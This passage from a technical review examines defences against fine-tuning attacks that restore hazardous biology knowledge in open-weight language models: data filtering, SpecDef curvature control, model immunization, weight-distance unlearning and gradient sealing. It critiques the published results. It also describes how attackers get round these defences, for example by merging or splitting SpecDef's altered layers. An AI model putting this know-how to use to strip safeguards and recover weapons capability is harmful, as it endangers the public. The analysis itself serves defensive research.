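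For example, suppose there are nine safe examples and every update moves the weight halfway to the label. The attacker then trains on the harmful example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss is 1% of what it would be at a weight of zero:

| Position of the harmful example | Final weight | Information about Y | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | ±0.5 | 1 bit | 16 updates |
| First | ±0.001 | 1 bit | 22 updates |
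| Left out | 0 | 0 bits | 22 updates |

In the first two rows, the sign of the weight reveals the label, however small the weight is. The model trained on the harmful example first still has the full bit of information, but it takes as long to relearn as a model never trained on that example. On a real computer, enough safe training would shrink the weight until it rounded to zero, which would erase the information.

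The team looked for the same pattern in Pythia-160M by inserting a fixed block of training on one task at different points in its training on general text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. The effect was strong near the end of training when the task was sorting news articles, but weaker when it was generating text. The team did not measure mutual information in these models, so only the one-weight example shows that the information stays exactly the same.

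### Does filtering still slow an attacker?

The most consequential experiment concerns the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, which had resisted fine-tuning much longer than models with earlier defences. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues compared the strictly filtered model with the unfiltered one. They trained both on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, with the answers, and kept 100 questions for testing. They also attacked a rescaled version of each model, chosen to speed up the filtered model and slow down the unfiltered one. The table shows averages over three runs of 293 updates, except for the last column, which gives medians:

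| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to be slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to be faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The rescaled filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once scaling is taken into account.

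The results don't support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy on the training questions includes answers that the attacker supplied, so the held-out questions are a better test of what the model can do. As released, the filtered model was 14.7 percentage points behind on these, and rescaling closed 8.7 points of the gap. The remaining 6 points are six questions out of 100, and the three runs of the rescaled filtered model had a standard deviation of 5 points. This is too little data to tell whether filtering still has a real effect.

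The comparison also breaks the team's own rule that a fair test should use the fastest version of each model. They sped up the filtered model but ran the unfiltered one only as released and in a slower version. A different rescaling might have sped up the unfiltered model too, which would have reopened the gap.

The original attack in *Deep Ignorance* used biology papers, whereas this one used exam questions. Learning to answer more questions in the same format may be much easier than learning biology from papers, especially because many WMDP questions test overlapping facts.

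The slowed unfiltered model is better evidence. It took longer than the released filtered model to reach 60% on the training questions, even though nobody had removed anything from it. A difference in relearning speed between two released models therefore does not reliably measure how much knowledge filtering kept out.

Other evidence suggests that filtering helps in some cases. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned several defended models until they scored above 60% on WMDP biology. At the fastest setting for each model, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* took about 126 updates, and nine unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B took between 20 and 66. But the Llama versions started from a stronger base model, and the team did not rescale any of these models. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*,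 report that the effects of filtering out whole scientific fields seem to last under fine-tuning, but that the effects of filtering out niche topics don't. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

### Controlling curvature

If information doesn't determine recovery time, a developer could try to control the training process directly. One approach makes the loss curve so steeply in some direction that an attacker can take only tiny steps. Take a loss with two weights,

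½(10,000x² + y²)

Each update multiplies x by 1 − 10,000η and y by 1 − η. If the learning rate η is above 0.0002, x grows with every update and training breaks down. Below that limit, y shrinks by less than 0.02% per update, so halving it takes about 3,500 updates. If both directions had a curvature of 1, a single update with η = 1 would bring both x and y to zero.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues build this into released models with a method called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values measure by how much. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number and adds a layer after each one to cancel the change. The model still computes the same function, but its loss has a much higher maximum curvature. They prove a lower bound on this curvature that grows in proportion to the largest singular value of the altered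 matrix.

They applied SpecDef to an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B. At high enough strength, every attack they tried made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text before it could relearn the biology. Before the attacks, SpecDef had changed scores on general tests by at most about one point. Three optimisers that adapt to curvature also failed against high-strength SpecDef. Weaker versions sometimes made relearning faster, because larger gradients also mean larger updates if training doesn't break down.

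The link from curvature to recovery time is less secure than the bound on curvature. For a convex loss with maximum curvature L, the best standard method is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2LD²/ε) − 1 updates

where D is the distance to the best weights. A higher L increases this number, but the formula gives a number of updates that is always enough. It doesn't show that any particular model needs that many, which is what a certificate would require. In the example with two weights, if y is already zero, one update with η = 0.0001 sets x to zero and removes the whole loss, however steep the curve.

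SpecDef assumes that the attacker fine-tunes the model as released. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues call this the "safety" setting, which includes people who remove a safeguard by accident. In the "security" setting, the attacker knows about the defence and tries to undo it. The researchers concede that such an attacker could simply merge the added layers with the altered ones. They also prove that hiding the change better wouldn't help much, because an attacker can split each altered layer into k layers, each with only the k-th root of the original stretch. With k = 3, a stretch of a million becomes three stretches of 100.

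This gives the attacker the advantage. To bring every stretch down to 10, the attacker must replace one layer with six if the developer used a factor of a million, or with nine if the factor was a billion. Making the factor a thousand times larger therefore increases the number of layers needed by only half. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model with every layer altered, undoing SpecDef made the defended model roughly 4 to 10 times larger, depending on the strength of the defence. That might deter someone with one small computer, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues don't expect it to stop a government. They argue that the same limit applies to any defence that works only by slowing convergence, provided that the inputs and the network's other components are well behaved.

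SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons to release an open-weight model. A follow-up, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026), is about controlling curvature for particular kinds of data. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues say its guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack, so the guarantees would not cover an attacker who violates those assumptions.

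Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that curvature is only half of the problem. The condition number κ is the highest curvature of the loss divided by the lowest, which is 10,000 in the example with two weights. They point out that a high κ doesn't guarantee slow training if the gradient at the released weights is large. They therefore also try to put the model on a plateau, where harmful data produces only small gradients. Their theorem limits how far the harmful loss can fall. For all but the smallest learning rates, it has the form

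remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ · starting loss − a weighted sum of squared gradients

after t updates, where both losses are measured from the lowest possible value. This is the right kind of bound for a certificate because it limits the attacker's progress.

The printed sum, however, leaves out the gradient at the released weights. In the example where one update removes the whole loss, the printed bound implies that at least 99.97% of the starting loss remains. Including the missing gradient fixes this, but the bound still depends on the gradients at every later step. The defence keeps gradients small only near the released weights, and an attacker who gets past that region may find large gradients.

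The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate and a strongly convex loss. Such a loss has zero gradient only at its minimum, so the theorem doesn't cover a perfectly flat plateau like the one at (0, 0) in the model with two weights. Language models don't have strongly convex losses. Nguyen and colleagues test attackers who vary their training settings and report that the defence holds up well, but those results are evidence only about the attacks they tested and don't extend the proof.

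### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, look for a property of the weights that predicts resistance to relearning. They use small image classifiers, which they can retrain from scratch for comparison. In one experiment, they used several methods to make a classifier unlearn 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, which lowered its accuracy on them to around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contains none of those photographs, restored accuracy to nearly 100% for several of the methods. A model that had never trained on the photographs stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the models that recovered must have kept information about them.

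The methods that resisted relearning best had moved the weights furthest from the original model's. Siddiqui and colleagues also measured accuracy along the straight line between the original and unlearned weights. For the weakest methods, accuracy stayed high along the whole line, which suggests that the unlearned model had barely left the original solution. For the more resistant methods, accuracy fell sharply partway along.

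They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the model by fine-tuning on the retain set. Another adds a term to the loss that rewards distance from the original weights. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images. A third method, which creates a drop in accuracy between the two models without moving the weights as far, was less effective. TAR, a defence that trains a language model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, did not make these classifiers more resistant.

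Siddiqui and colleagues consider an attacker who has the weights, the whole retain set and at most 100 of the forgotten images, and who fine-tunes for only ten passes through the data. They don't prove a minimum recovery time for any attacker. Distance between weights couldn't guarantee one by itself, because rescaling can move the weights arbitrarily far without changing what the model does. Adding noise resembles the certified method of noisy fine-tuning, but without the limits on weights and gradients that that method's proof requires.

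### Sealing gradients

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the gradients through which a model would learn forbidden material, including material it never knew. Their attacker has the weights and new data on the forbidden subject, and can choose the training objective, optimiser and schedule. An attack succeeds if the model becomes good at the forbidden subject and still performs acceptably on ordinary tasks. The second condition leaves out an important attacker, since someone who wants help with a weapon may not care whether the model can still do anything else.

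The definition of success covers many attacks, but the theorem covers only one small update of plain gradient descent. Let g be the gradient on the attacker's data, and let g_S be the part of it in the directions that affect the forbidden capability. For a small learning rate η,

gain in capability ≤ η · C · ‖g_S‖ + a term proportional to η²

where C limits how fast the capability can change as the weights move. Shrinking g_S therefore limits the first update. The theorem doesn't limit the second one, because the first update can change the gradient.

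The method shrinks the gradient using the gates in a language model's layers. Each gate applies a function called SiLU, whose slope is 0.5 when its input is 0 but only about 0.0004 in size when its input is −10. A gate with a very negative input therefore passes on almost no gradient. The developer briefly trains a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material to find which gates become more active. The developer then trains the original model to keep the inputs to those gates strongly negative on forbidden text, while also suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary abilities.

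In practice, the seal was partial. In a two-billion-parameter model, the average slope at the chosen gates fell by about 24% on forbidden text and by 11% on text the model was supposed to handle normally. Training on forbidden data then partly reversed the change.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested the method on Zephyr-7B, using separate sets of documents for the defence and the attack. The table gives WMDP accuracy after 125 updates of the attack:

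| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| Gradient sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient sealing had the lowest scores, but RMU scored within a point of it in biology without controlling gradients. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues brought an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B back above 60% in about 23 updates, so the attack on Zephyr was probably too weak to distinguish between the defences.

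The results on TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never learned about, were mixed. When the attacker's questions differed from the developer's, sealing reduced the highest extraction score an attack reached on a useful one-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.1% to 27.9%. With Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, the score halfway through the attack was 92.9% with sealing and 90.9% without any defence. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even where the sealed model's score stayed lower, it had started lower and the gap narrowed, so the comparison doesn't establish that the sealed model learned more slowly throughout.

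*Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes another way to block harmful gradients, using an added layer that separates harmful samples from safe ones. Training on safe data left this separation intact. The safeguard can also survive training on harmful data if the layer blocks every harmful sample, but it fails once some get through and their gradients reach the weights. An attacker who has the model can check which samples get through before training on them.
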